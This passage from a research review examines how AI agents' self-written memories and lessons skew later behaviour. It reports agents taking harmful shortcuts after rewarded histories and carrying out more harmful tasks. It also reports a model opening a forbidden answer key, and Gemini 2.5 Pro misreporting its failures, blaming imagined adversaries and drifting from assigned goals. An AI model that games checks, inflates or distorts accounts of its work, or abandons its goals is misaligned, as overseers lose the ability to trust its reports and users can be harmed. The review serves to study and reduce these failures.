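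For a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories by hand in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and no model took it without the history. In one case, a medical agent whose past reassurances had received good feedback told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The test covers only the read step, because the agents did not write the histories themselves.

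The researchers also told the agents to treat memories as reference only and to make their own decisions. Across the seven models they tested, this reduced the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. The agents had followed their memories partly because they had no instructions about how much weight to give them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a broader test with seven models. The agents learned only from ordinary, harmless web or household tasks, and the researchers then gave them harmful ones. Some agents used Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from past tasks and then stays fixed. Others used ReasoningBank, which adds lessons as the agent works. With Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models carried out more of the harmful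 tasks in all three sets of tests.

The table shows results for ReasoningBank on 100 harmful browser tasks, after the agents had learned from harmless tasks on a discussion site. For the last column, the researchers removed the memories and made the instructions longer by the same amount.

| Model | No memory | With memories | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
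| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The memories look harmless. One records that an agent can complete a task by following a sequence of steps, even if some of the steps aren't strictly required. An agent with this and two similar memories in its context was told to open a cabinet and break a window. It planned both actions and cited the memories as its reasons. Retrieving more memories at a time made agents less safe, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety as it gained experience. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the share of unsafe responses from Qwen3-32B rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

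Some of this effect came from agents becoming more competent, rather than from a change in what they were willing to do. Annotators examined the cases in which adding memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent had originally failed to produce a properly formatted plan, not refused the task, and the memories fixed the format. These made up at most 17% of the cases on browser tasks, but between 18% and 39% on household tasks, depending on the model. The browser results are therefore better evidence that the memories changed the agents' priorities.

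The test with longer instructions rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of having any memories at all. That effect produced most of ReasoningBank's benefit in the earlier test with meaningless characters. In the household examples, the text introducing the memories also includes an instruction to discuss each one "and then take action", which the longer instructions lacked. An irrelevant note presented in the same way as the memories would have been a better comparison.

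A further experiment suggests that content does matter. Zhao and colleagues mixed the harmless experience with memories of 50 harmful tasks. The agent became steadily less safe when these memories showed it carrying out the tasks, but memories of it refusing largely prevented the decline. However, agents with stored refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks, probably because they had started refusing reasonable requests. Agents with a mixture of both kinds of memory fell in between on household tasks.

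### Which way the bias points

These findings suggest that a memory full of successes could make an agent more likely to act, to be overconfident and to do whatever its grader rewards. The evidence is strongest for the first effect. The tests behind it covered several models and two memory systems, and measured which harmful requests the agents carried out.

An agent's notes can push it towards acting rather than refusing even if they contain no errors. An accurate record of a hundred harmless web tasks would contain no refusals, because none of the tasks called for one. More honest grading would not change that, because the agent's experience is one-sided. The effect of stored refusals shows that the push can also go the other way, since an agent that often meets harmful requests and records its refusals could become too cautious. But most agents spend their time on ordinary work, so the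 push would usually be towards acting. Discarding failures would strengthen it if a grader counted justified refusals as failures.

Models grade their own work too generously and often claim to have done more than they did. Records inflated in this way could make an agent overconfident, because an agent that reads about an unbroken run of successes has less reason to check its work or warn a user about risks. None of these studies measured whether agents with inflated memories do either of these things less.

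The refund case supports the idea that agents drift towards what the grader rewards, but Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, found that this does not happen in every system. An agent wrote four answers for each task and stored the one that scored highest with a grader that preferred longer answers. A second agent read these memories while answering new questions, and Liu measured how far its scores shifted from those of an agent reading unbiased memories. The shift was 13.18 on an older DeepSeek model, so the preference for length had clearly spread, but it was 0.00 on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

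Liu also tested a grader that preferred answers citing authorities. The paper's abstract gives a shift of 11.45 for this preference, but that figure comes from a single early run, and all 15 controlled runs gave 0.00. The preference for authorities therefore did not spread reliably, and the preference for length spread in only one of three models.

These results are a good reason not to assume that all of a grader's preferences will spread through memory, but they are weak evidence that newer models are immune. The main comparisons used only six test tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a single run. A shift of exactly zero is also surprising, because almost any change to a model's context slightly changes the length of its answers. The measure may have missed small effects, or the models may have barely used the memories when answering.

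The preferences Liu tested also concern style, which may be easy to lose when an agent writes a note. When a language model summarised the memories before the second agent read them, the shift on the older DeepSeek model fell by 84%, to 2.03. A summary of a long answer is short, so it no longer shows the next agent that long answers did well. The customer-service agent's conclusion that refunds earn high ratings fits in one sentence, so a summary could easily keep it.

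## Carrying complaints and blame forward

An agent can overstate its successes and still fill its notes with complaints. If it writes that a tool was broken or a manager unreasonable, it explains a failure without blaming itself. A later session that reads the complaint may check its own work less. It may also give less weight to the manager's requests, which would change the agent's effective values.

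### The overwork experiment

Alex Imas, Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen tested in February 2026 whether bad working conditions change the attitudes that models express. Their report, Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, takes in 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Free Systems is a research lab that Hall, a political economist at Stanford, founded. The researchers told each model that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four things independently:

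- *Work.* In half the sessions, the manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear, specific feedback. In the other half, the manager sent adequate work back for five or six rounds of revision, remarking only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".
- *Pay.* Some agents learned that all four workers had earned the same credits. Others learned that the shares were unequal because of performance, because of a coin flip, or because a human-operated system received more.
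- *Manager's tone.* The manager was either respectful and collaborative or curt and hierarchical.
- *Stakes.* Half the agents heard nothing about consequences. The other half heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

The researchers ran all 32 combinations, so they could estimate each factor's effect separately. Afterwards, every agent rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements were about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI systems.

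The work itself affected the agents' views more than pay or the manager's tone, neither of which had a large effect on any model. Agents whose summaries the manager kept rejecting expressed less faith in the system, and the largest change was in their support for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models did not change in these ways.

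The shift in faith in the system was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most about 0.3 points. Imas, Hall and Nguyen also express it as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two group averages by *s*, the standard deviation within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{rejected}} - \bar{x}_{\text{accepted}}}{s}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The largest effect was −0.6, for Sonnet. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the average Sonnet agent after repeated rejection expressed less faith in the system than about 73% of those whose work the manager had accepted.

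A small change of opinion can produce a *d* of this size if the answers vary little. If Sonnet's answers moved by 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, their standard deviation was 0.5, which is plausible because copies of one model tend to answer alike. In a group of people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same movement would give a *d* of −0.2. The researchers regard their estimates as conservative because a few rounds of pointless revision are a mild form of overwork.

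It is harder to tell what about the work caused the shift. The agents with rejected work had more rounds to complete, less useful feedback and a manager who was plainly arbitrary. They also had a longer conversation in their context by the time of the survey. Another group of agents, given five rounds of revision with a good reason for each, would help separate these causes.

### What the agents told their successors

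In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers asked agents to write a brief note after working under these conditions. They told the agents to imagine saving it for a future instance "who will be working in a different setting" and to cover "the most important things you noticed, learned, or realized during this session" in two or three paragraphs.

The agents rarely wrote about politics but almost always described their working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned "Future Worker C" about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily, and urged it to remember "the feeling of having no voice". Gemini also advised the worker to look for a means of recourse in any new workplace and, if there was none, to guard against frustration and "simply execute the task as given".

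New agents then read the notes and did the light version of the work. Those who read notes from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected expressed more radical attitudes on average, even though their own manager had treated them well. Imas, Hall and Nguyen call this result preliminary because they kept the follow-up small to save money.

If this finding holds up, a note can change its reader's political attitudes without containing any political opinions. A developer who searched the notes for ideology would find almost nothing to remove. The reader seems to have drawn its own political conclusions from the description of the work.

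But the complaints may have been accurate. The manager really did reject adequate work without explanation, and reporting this in a note does not distort the record. Any distortion would be in how much of the note the agent gave to the complaint, or in how widely it applied the complaint. Gemini leans towards applying it widely, since its advice prepares the next agent for arbitrary rules in a workplace that neither of them has seen.

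### Playing the part of an overworked employee

The most common objection is that the agents were only role-playing. A reader commenting on Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* argued that the models had recognised a familiar pattern, the frustrated worker under a bad manager, and completed it. The reader added that human class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependence, and that models have neither.

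The researchers largely accept this description. They write that the agents are "roleplaying" in a sense. In June 2026, Hall told Gilson (*A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, 2026) that the overworked agents had adopted the persona of a typical Reddit user who distrusts American capitalism. The researchers reply that the practical consequences don't depend on whether the attitudes are genuine. An agent playing such a part could still decide insurance claims or shortlist job applicants differently. The critical reader agreed that the result about notes matters either way, because agents are passing text to one another without human review.

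This reply is sound for effective values, but the objection still affects how far the result generalises. The name "Worker C", the manager and the wages all encourage a model to answer as an employee would, and a different framing might produce different answers. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested language models on classic psychology experiments in 41,904 trials, found that a single sentence about the agent's persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect. A useful test would give agents the same unexplained rejections from an automatic checker, with no manager, wages or colleagues. If their attitudes still shifted, the employment framing would not be the cause.

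The models may also have known they were being studied. The researchers found clear signs of this in some of the agents' writing, and they accept that it may limit how well the results apply to ordinary work. Another of Imas's readers suspected that a contrived task followed by a survey would itself prompt Marxist answers, but allowed that it could also do the opposite. Equal suspicion in every group would not explain why the groups differed, but suspicion could explain it if agents whose work was rejected guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Some of the effects in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* did appear only when the prompt named the experiment.

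The request for a note may also have steered agents towards writing about their working conditions, because it left them few other topics. Imas, Hall and Nguyen compare the notes to the files in which working agents save strategies for similar tasks. But they told the agents that the next instance would work in a different setting, where tips about this rubric would be of little use. An agent writing for a successor doing the same job might fill the page with advice on summarising documents.

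### From attitudes to conduct

The survey also measured opinions, not behaviour. The researchers suggest that agents that think a system is unfair may shirk or even sabotage their work, and plan to test this. Hall gives the example of a news-summarising agent that might or might not write different summaries after being overworked.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) provides some evidence that repeated rejection can affect a model's conduct. The researchers rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, up to seven times, or gave it the same number of neutral replies. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key, claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or agreeing with something false. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Both groups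 had the same number of turns, so conversation length can't explain the difference.

Almost all of the increase came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often. In one case, it wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now read the key. Rejection did not make it worse at correcting arithmetic errors, an unrelated task. This looks more like the model taking a shortcut on a task it can't complete than becoming more willing to break rules in general.

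No notes were involved, and without them the effect might have been brief. Another model scored the frustration in Gemma's replies, and the score dropped almost to zero after one neutral turn. A note written when the frustration was highest could preserve it after it would otherwise have faded. Researchers could test this by having Gemma write a note after seven rejections, then offering the answer key to a new session that has read the note.

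Models also differ in how they react to rejection. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reported the highest frustration score that each of several models reached during eight-turn number puzzles. Gemma 3 27B reached 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 6 and OLMo 3.1 32B reached 4. A result from Gemma may therefore be weak evidence about a calmer model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village

The longest public record of an agent writing about its own setbacks comes from the AI Village, an experiment by the charity AI Digest. Models from several companies each have a computer, share a group chat and usually receive a new goal every week. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after about every 40 actions, the software encourages an agent to write down what it wants to remember. The agent adds this to its memory and continues with a fresh context. When the memory gets too long, the agent has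 to shorten it. The memory survives changes of goal, so an agent can still have its explanation for one failure in memory when it starts unrelated work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025. That summer, while the agents were competing to sell the most merchandise, it reported that a website's "Publish" button did not respond, that the wrong program kept opening and that it could not reach its own files. On 9 July, it published a plea for help. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes its explanation that it was stuck "due to a fundamentally broken environment" and not for lack of effort. The next day, a staff member found that Gemini had mostly been clicking in the wrong places.

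Gemini later wrote its own history of the contest, AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and the organisers added corrections. Gemini blamed the browser's password manager, which was working properly. It described racing to list its T-shirt with a day to go, but it had uploaded the shirt with five days left and opened its first shop more than a week before that. It presented its plea for help as a last resort, although it had already emailed the help desk and ignored the answer. It reported the diagnosis that it had been misclicking, but a few lines later it blamed "more bugs on other platforms". The organisers confirmed one real fault, in its terminal, but their other corrections to its account of its troubles all made its circumstances look better than it had described. Gemini wrote the piece for the public, perhaps exaggerating for drama, so it is only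 indirect evidence about Gemini's private notes.

The agents kept complaining after they were told about their mistakes. In September 2025, a staff member advised them to have "a very strong prior on operator error", because almost all their earlier bug reports had turned out to be misclicks or misunderstandings. According to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, the agents abandoned the week's debates to document bugs, and could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested. Another model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

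Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside observers who call their account unscientific, describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* what happened to these reports over the following months. Gemini named its difficulties, calling one the "Paperclip-Labyrinth", and wrote of "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers". After staff again explained that the problems were mainly user error, it recorded the event in its memory as "The Day 252 Operational Reset". It now wrote that the named failures were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

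That correction did not last either. In 2026, Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed proof of an intelligent adversary working through the system. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) counts 58 reports of hostile attacks in the week before 22 June. By then, Gemini treated even its successes as evidence of the adversary. When an ordinary web search worked, it announced that it had "bypassed the network blockade" and inferred that the adversary was filtering by keyword.

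The organisers asked the other agents to help, and these agents persuaded Gemini to fetch a web page from the command line and to simulate installing some software. Both worked. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the agents needed nine minutes to change Gemini's mind. Gemini formally retracted its theory, and the full correction was still in its memory a week later. It again accepted the goals it was given but was no better at achieving them, and it now blamed its difficulties on bugs instead of an enemy.

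AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that includes another summary by a model, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long". In November 2026, Gemini reported that a website's search and filters were completely broken, then conceded that its tests were flawed. In the part of its memory published with the profile, Gemini blames its own overconfidence for four failed code contributions but still says "a critical GUI failure" forced it to work from the command line.

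### What one agent can show

Gemini's priorities visibly changed. In the week of the 58 reports, its assigned goal was to play text adventure games, but it spent its time documenting attacks and trying to publish its manifesto. In a later post about a security incident at another company, AI Village lists this among the clearest cases of an agent drifting from its goals. The change was in its behaviour, which the overwork experiment did not measure, and it lasted across many sessions. Nobody told Gemini to write about hostility or surveyed it afterwards.

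This evidence comes from one agent, and nobody ran a copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an empty memory for comparison. Some of its behaviour probably doesn't depend on memory. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* reported in 2025 that ordinary users were seeing similar outbursts from Gemini, which a Google product lead attributed to a looping bug. But Gemini directed those outbursts at itself, while in most of the Village reports it blamed the computer.

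Gemini went back to reporting bugs while the correction was still in its memory, which suggests that its notes were not the only source of the blame and that the model tends to blame its tools afresh whenever a click goes wrong. Its belief in a hostile adversary, by contrast, grew over weeks from accumulated reports and disappeared, at least briefly, when the agent rewrote its account. The notes may therefore have turned a habit of blaming tools into a lasting theory about who was responsible. However, the conversation with the other agents happened at the same time as the rewrite and could also have made the belief disappear.

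Such a theory is hard for the agent itself to disprove, because an agent that thinks a tool is broken stops trying it, as in the hot stove effect. The theory can also spread to other agents. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents in the Village stop attempting tasks after the Gemini agents had described the platform as broken. In another case they saw, a staff member told Gemini 3 Pro that its bug reports were probably mistakes, and tests confirmed this. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, and did not mention the staff member. A later session reading that memory would have no reason to value the staff's advice.

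### Measuring the share of complaints

None of this shows that agents record complaints more readily than other experiences. To show that, researchers would have to compare the share of complaints in the notes with their share in the experience log. The overwork notes alone aren't enough evidence. If a manager rejects five summaries and accepts the sixth, 83% of the verdicts are rejections, so a note mostly about rejection would be proportionate.

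A better experiment would give each agent ten verdicts from a manager, five favourable and five unfavourable, in random order. The verdicts should be equally long, detailed and useful for future work, because a sensible agent will record an informative problem before a routine success. Let *a* be the share of unfavourable verdicts that appear in the note and *b* the share of favourable ones. The ratio *a*/*b* measures the bias, as it does for recorded successes and failures. Researchers should repeat the test with other mixtures of verdicts, and with instructions to record only what the next session needs to do the job.

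Blame needs its own test, in which the researchers know the cause of every failure. Some failures could come from the agent's own misclicks and others from faults the researchers plant in the software. The researchers should then report how often the agent blames the software for its own mistakes and how often it blames itself for a software fault. Suppose the agent causes 90 of 100 failures and gets the cause wrong 20% of the time in both directions. It will record 26 software faults when there were only 10. Comparing those totals would make the agent look defensive, but the equal error rates would show that it misjudges causes without favoring itself.

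A study outside the laboratory could use AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 165,000 memories that agents wrote for themselves and 1.14 million computer-use turns with screenshots. For each stretch of work between two memory entries, one group of people could judge from the screenshots what failed and why, while another classified the later entry without seeing the work. The first group would need to rely on the screenshots because AI Digest warns that agents misreport what happened. Researchers would also need to account for changes in the software, which the dataset documents by date. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the other agents would show whether it was unusual in how often things went wrong or in how often it recorded them.

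## Lessons drawn from one lucky or unlucky outcome

An agent can record a failure accurately and still learn the wrong thing from it. Suppose the furniture shop uses two couriers, one that delivers on time nine times in ten and another that does so six times in ten. The agent books the more reliable courier, and the van breaks down. The booking was the right decision, and one late delivery among hundreds barely changes the courier's on-time rate. But if the agent writes that this courier is unreliable, it may book the other one in its next session.

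### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person deciding knew at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

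The students knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the result gave them no information about the quality of the decision. The researchers asked eight of them whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet those seven showed the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was large (Cohen's *d* of 0.77 to 1.1), and it was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

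Learning from results is often sensible. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck. You learn something from each draw if you don't know how many of the cards are red, but nothing if you know the deck is an ordinary one and you put the card back each time. An agent whose tool has just failed may not know whether the failure was bad luck or the first sign of a fault. A clean test of outcome bias therefore needs tasks where the agent already knows the odds.

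### Two tools of known reliability

Nakayashiki built 256 such tasks, including exporting data, sending invoices and rebuilding a search index. Each went through four steps:

1. A log shows how two tools performed over their last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. They cost the same.
2. In a scripted previous run, an agent uses one of the tools. The experimenter decides whether it succeeds or hits a temporary error.
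3. A model reads this run and writes a lesson from it, following the instructions that ReasoningBank uses.
4. A fresh session of the same model sees the log, the result of the previous run and one note, then names the tool it will use first.

One more result could never change which tool was better. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145, or about 60%. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

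Let *Y* be the share of next runs in which the model names the worse tool, after the better tool has either failed (*f*) or succeeded (*s*). The main measure is

$$(Y_{f,\,\text{lesson}} - Y_{s,\,\text{lesson}}) - (Y_{f,\,\text{irrelevant}} - Y_{s,\,\text{irrelevant}})$$

The first bracket gives the effect of the previous result on sessions that read a lesson about it. The second gives its effect on sessions that read an irrelevant note, so subtracting it removes the effect of simply knowing that the tool failed. With the average rates for the eleven models, in percentage points, this is

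$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2$$

with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

The lesson had this effect only when the session also received news of the failure. When the experimenter showed a session the lesson from a failure but told it that the better tool had just succeeded, the session chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The study didn't include a note that repeated the news without advice, so some of the effect could come from reading about the failure twice.

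Half of the logs included a statement that failures were "independent one-off events", which makes the task like drawing from the ordinary deck. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points with this statement and 18.1 without it. Without the statement, switching tools is not clearly a mistake, because a recent error might mean that something has broken. But agents given the irrelevant note had the same reason to suspect a fault and almost never switched. The lesson added no observations, although agents that read it could have thought it did, since they knew only that it came from earlier runs. The 4.2-point effect is therefore the safer estimate of how often lessons caused a clear mistake.

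### Bad luck carried forward and good luck did not

Nakayashiki also tested the opposite case, in which the agent had used the worse tool and it happened to work. Sessions that read a lesson from this lucky success chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those that read an irrelevant note. The effect on the equivalent of the main measure was 0.2 points. Under the study's plan, this supports only the conclusion that the effect is below 10 points, so some harm is still possible. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, sessions that read the lesson chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks, while those that read the irrelevant note never did.

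These results suggest that lessons push agents away from whatever just failed, without an equal pull towards whatever just worked. If an agent's choices are mostly sound, most of its unlucky failures will follow sound choices, so the lessons will mostly push it away from those. The hot stove effect could then preserve the error. But the study can't show whether lessons also help agents abandon bad choices, because after the worse tool failed, agents given an irrelevant note already chose the better one 99.9% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

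The same effect could also discourage an agent from asking for approval, checking results or admitting mistakes, though this is an inference from a study of tool choice. A model may treat honesty as an obligation and the choice of courier as a matter of convenience, in which case one bad result would affect its honesty much less.

The effect could also be small in practice. If a tool fails in 13% of runs and the agent switches after 11.6% of those failures, it will switch after about 1.5 runs in 100. One success might then end the lesson's influence, since the lesson had so little effect after good news. But a working agent may have dozens of similar lessons in its notes and no reliable log to check them against. Nakayashiki tested neither condition, and the previous runs were scripted rather than carried out by the models.

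The log may also explain why good luck had so little effect, because any lesson in favour of the worse tool conflicted with it. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated had no such log when it drew its lesson from one highly rated refund. Lucky successes could be more dangerous when nothing in the agent's context shows how often the same action goes wrong.

### How the writing instruction contributes

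The asymmetry may also come from what the model is asked to write. ReasoningBank, the system Ouyang and colleagues describe, extracts strategies from successes, and pitfalls and guardrails from failures. Under its failure instruction, the model must work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future, and prefer "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". In Nakayashiki's tasks, the correct answer was that the agent had chosen well and should do the same again. An instruction to find a remedy makes this answer less likely. The scripts may have contributed too, since the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

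One lesson shows how a request for a recovery procedure can lead to a bad choice. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent in this position should try the other tool in the same run. This is good advice in the middle of a failed run, but the agent in the next session applied it at the start of a new one, and so preferred a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs to one that had succeeded in 309. In another lesson, Grok 4.7 went further and dismissed the evidence itself: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check."

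Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, found a more extreme effect of asking for fixes. They gave models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose which guards, program components that block particular errors, to switch on. Every move in the records was legal, so the correct choice was none, but the instruction referred to "failing games". In some records, a square happened to come up repeatedly, which broke no rule. In 15 of 60 runs with these records, the model switched on a guard against breaking a special rule and cited violations that had not occurred. It never did so in 60 runs without the repeated square.

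The invented violations disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced "failing games" with "logged games". They also disappeared when the researchers stated that the list of rules was complete, so the wording was only one of several necessary conditions. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. When the researchers let models add guards over several rounds but not remove any, the unnecessary guard came back even with the neutral wording.

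Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences that asked the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, warned that one result proves little, and told it to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. With these sentences, sessions chose the worse tool after a chance failure 7.5% of the time instead of 11.6%. The second change used the same instruction for successes and failures and added: "If nothing about how the task should be done needs to change, say so." This lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it's unclear from the study whether the neutral wording or the permission to change nothing was responsible, because they were tested together.

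### Differences between models

The averages conceal large differences. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Lesson, with three added sentences | Lesson, same instruction for all results | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
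| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The study's statistical test detected the effect in the first six models. Nakayashiki treats these individual results as exploratory, because the main test concerned the average.

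Before the experiment, Nakayashiki decided that a new instruction would count as reducing harm only if it lowered both the main measure above and the gap between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a failure. The 95% interval for each change also had to lie entirely below zero. Both instructions met this standard on average, but neither met it for all six affected models. The three added sentences met it for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Qwen's drop from 39.1% to 33.1% was small enough to be chance, and Mistral's rate rose slightly. The single instruction met the standard for every affected model except Mistral.

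Both instructions could also have a drawback that this experiment couldn't reveal, because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable. If a tool really had broken, a model allowed to change nothing might fail to warn the next session.

Whether the lessons named the worse tool doesn't explain why some models switched to it more often than others. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from failures, yet its later sessions never chose that tool. In one lesson, it described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. Grok never named the worse tool in these lessons, but its later sessions still switched to it 10.5% of the time.

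When a note in memory told the models to use the worse tool without giving a reason, Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok chose that tool four times. But both were much more likely to switch after reading their own lessons, so a developer who tested them only with planted commands would have missed the problem.

### Luck over a series of tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write many lessons in succession. They ran whole series of web tasks three times without memory and three times with each of two memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (which learns only from successes). In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs when the agent had a memory. On one group of tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues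 gave the agents the true result of each task, so generous grading can't explain the increase. They attribute it to early chance differences that change the agent's notes, which then affect its later work and notes. But three runs give only a rough measure of variation.

The copies of an agent diverged but didn't all move in one direction, which is evidence of noise. The order of the tasks had a more consistent effect. ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points in the usual order, which starts with easy tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points in a random order. Lessons from failures may not explain the drop, even though a random order brings more failures early on, because Agent Workflow Memory also did worse and it writes no such lessons. Its success rate on one set of tasks was 49.1%, compared with 54.8% without memory. Ye and colleagues suspect that unclear tasks were partly responsible,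 because such tasks led agents to store plausible advice that didn't apply.

### Waiting for repeated evidence

An obvious remedy is to wait for a second case before storing a lesson. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) compared two memories in a simulated trading task. One created a rule after a single episode suggested it. The other required two episodes that suggested the same strategy under the same conditions.

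On new episodes similar to the earlier ones, the agent with single-episode rules scored 0.46 below an agent with no memory, while the agent that waited scored only 0.04 below. The best method that Lin and colleagues tested scored 1.60 above the agent with no memory. Waiting therefore avoided most of the harm but brought no benefit on these episodes.

Waiting may also make an agent slower to adapt. When the researchers reversed the market pattern, the single-episode memory improved by 0.72 after two new episodes, relative to the agent without memory, and the more cautious one got worse by 0.18. These results fit the expected trade-off, but none of the changes after the reversal were statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

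Requiring a suggestion to occur twice before storing it as a rule also offers little protection against a bias that favours one kind of lesson. Suppose a good tool fails in 12% of runs. Two particular runs will both fail only 1.4% of the time, but the second failure will come after about 17 runs on average. If the model suggests switching tools after each failure, the memory will soon contain a bad rule to switch. To avoid this, the agent would have to weigh the failures against the successes in between, but the memory that Lin and colleagues tested required only that a suggestion recur.

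Another approach is to attempt the same task several times and compare the results. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that one failure can't show whether the plan was bad or the agent carried out a good plan badly, and that a success can hide faulty reasoning. Its system stores nothing when every attempt succeeds for sound reasons. On web tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 72.9% of the time with Hippo and 64.2% without memory. Comparing attempts can't fully explain the improvement, because the version of ReasoningBank in the same test also compared them and reached only 64.4%. Hippo also revises old lessons and states when each one applies. Many decisions that matter for an agent's values allow only one attempt. For example, an agent can't admit the same mistake to the same customer several times to see how the customer usually reacts.

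## Rules written more broadly than the episode supports

An agent can learn something correct from an episode and still apply it to the wrong cases. For example, a manager made an exception for one £140 refund, and the furniture-shop agent wrote a note treating it as a rule for all refunds up to £150.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents extend permissions, requests about feedback and repair procedures beyond the episodes they came from. Every remembered episode was harmless, and nobody tampered with the agents' memories. Most of the tests used five Claude models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison.

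### Scope in writing and in reading

Liang and colleagues treat scope as a set of situations. Let *H* be the history of an episode and sc(*H*) the situations in which that history justifies the preference or procedure the agent took from it. For a memory *m*, sc(*m*) is the set of situations its wording covers, and sc<sub>π</sub>(*m*) is the set in which the agent *π* actually acts on it. The agent has overgeneralised at the write step if the wording covers any situation that the history does not justify:

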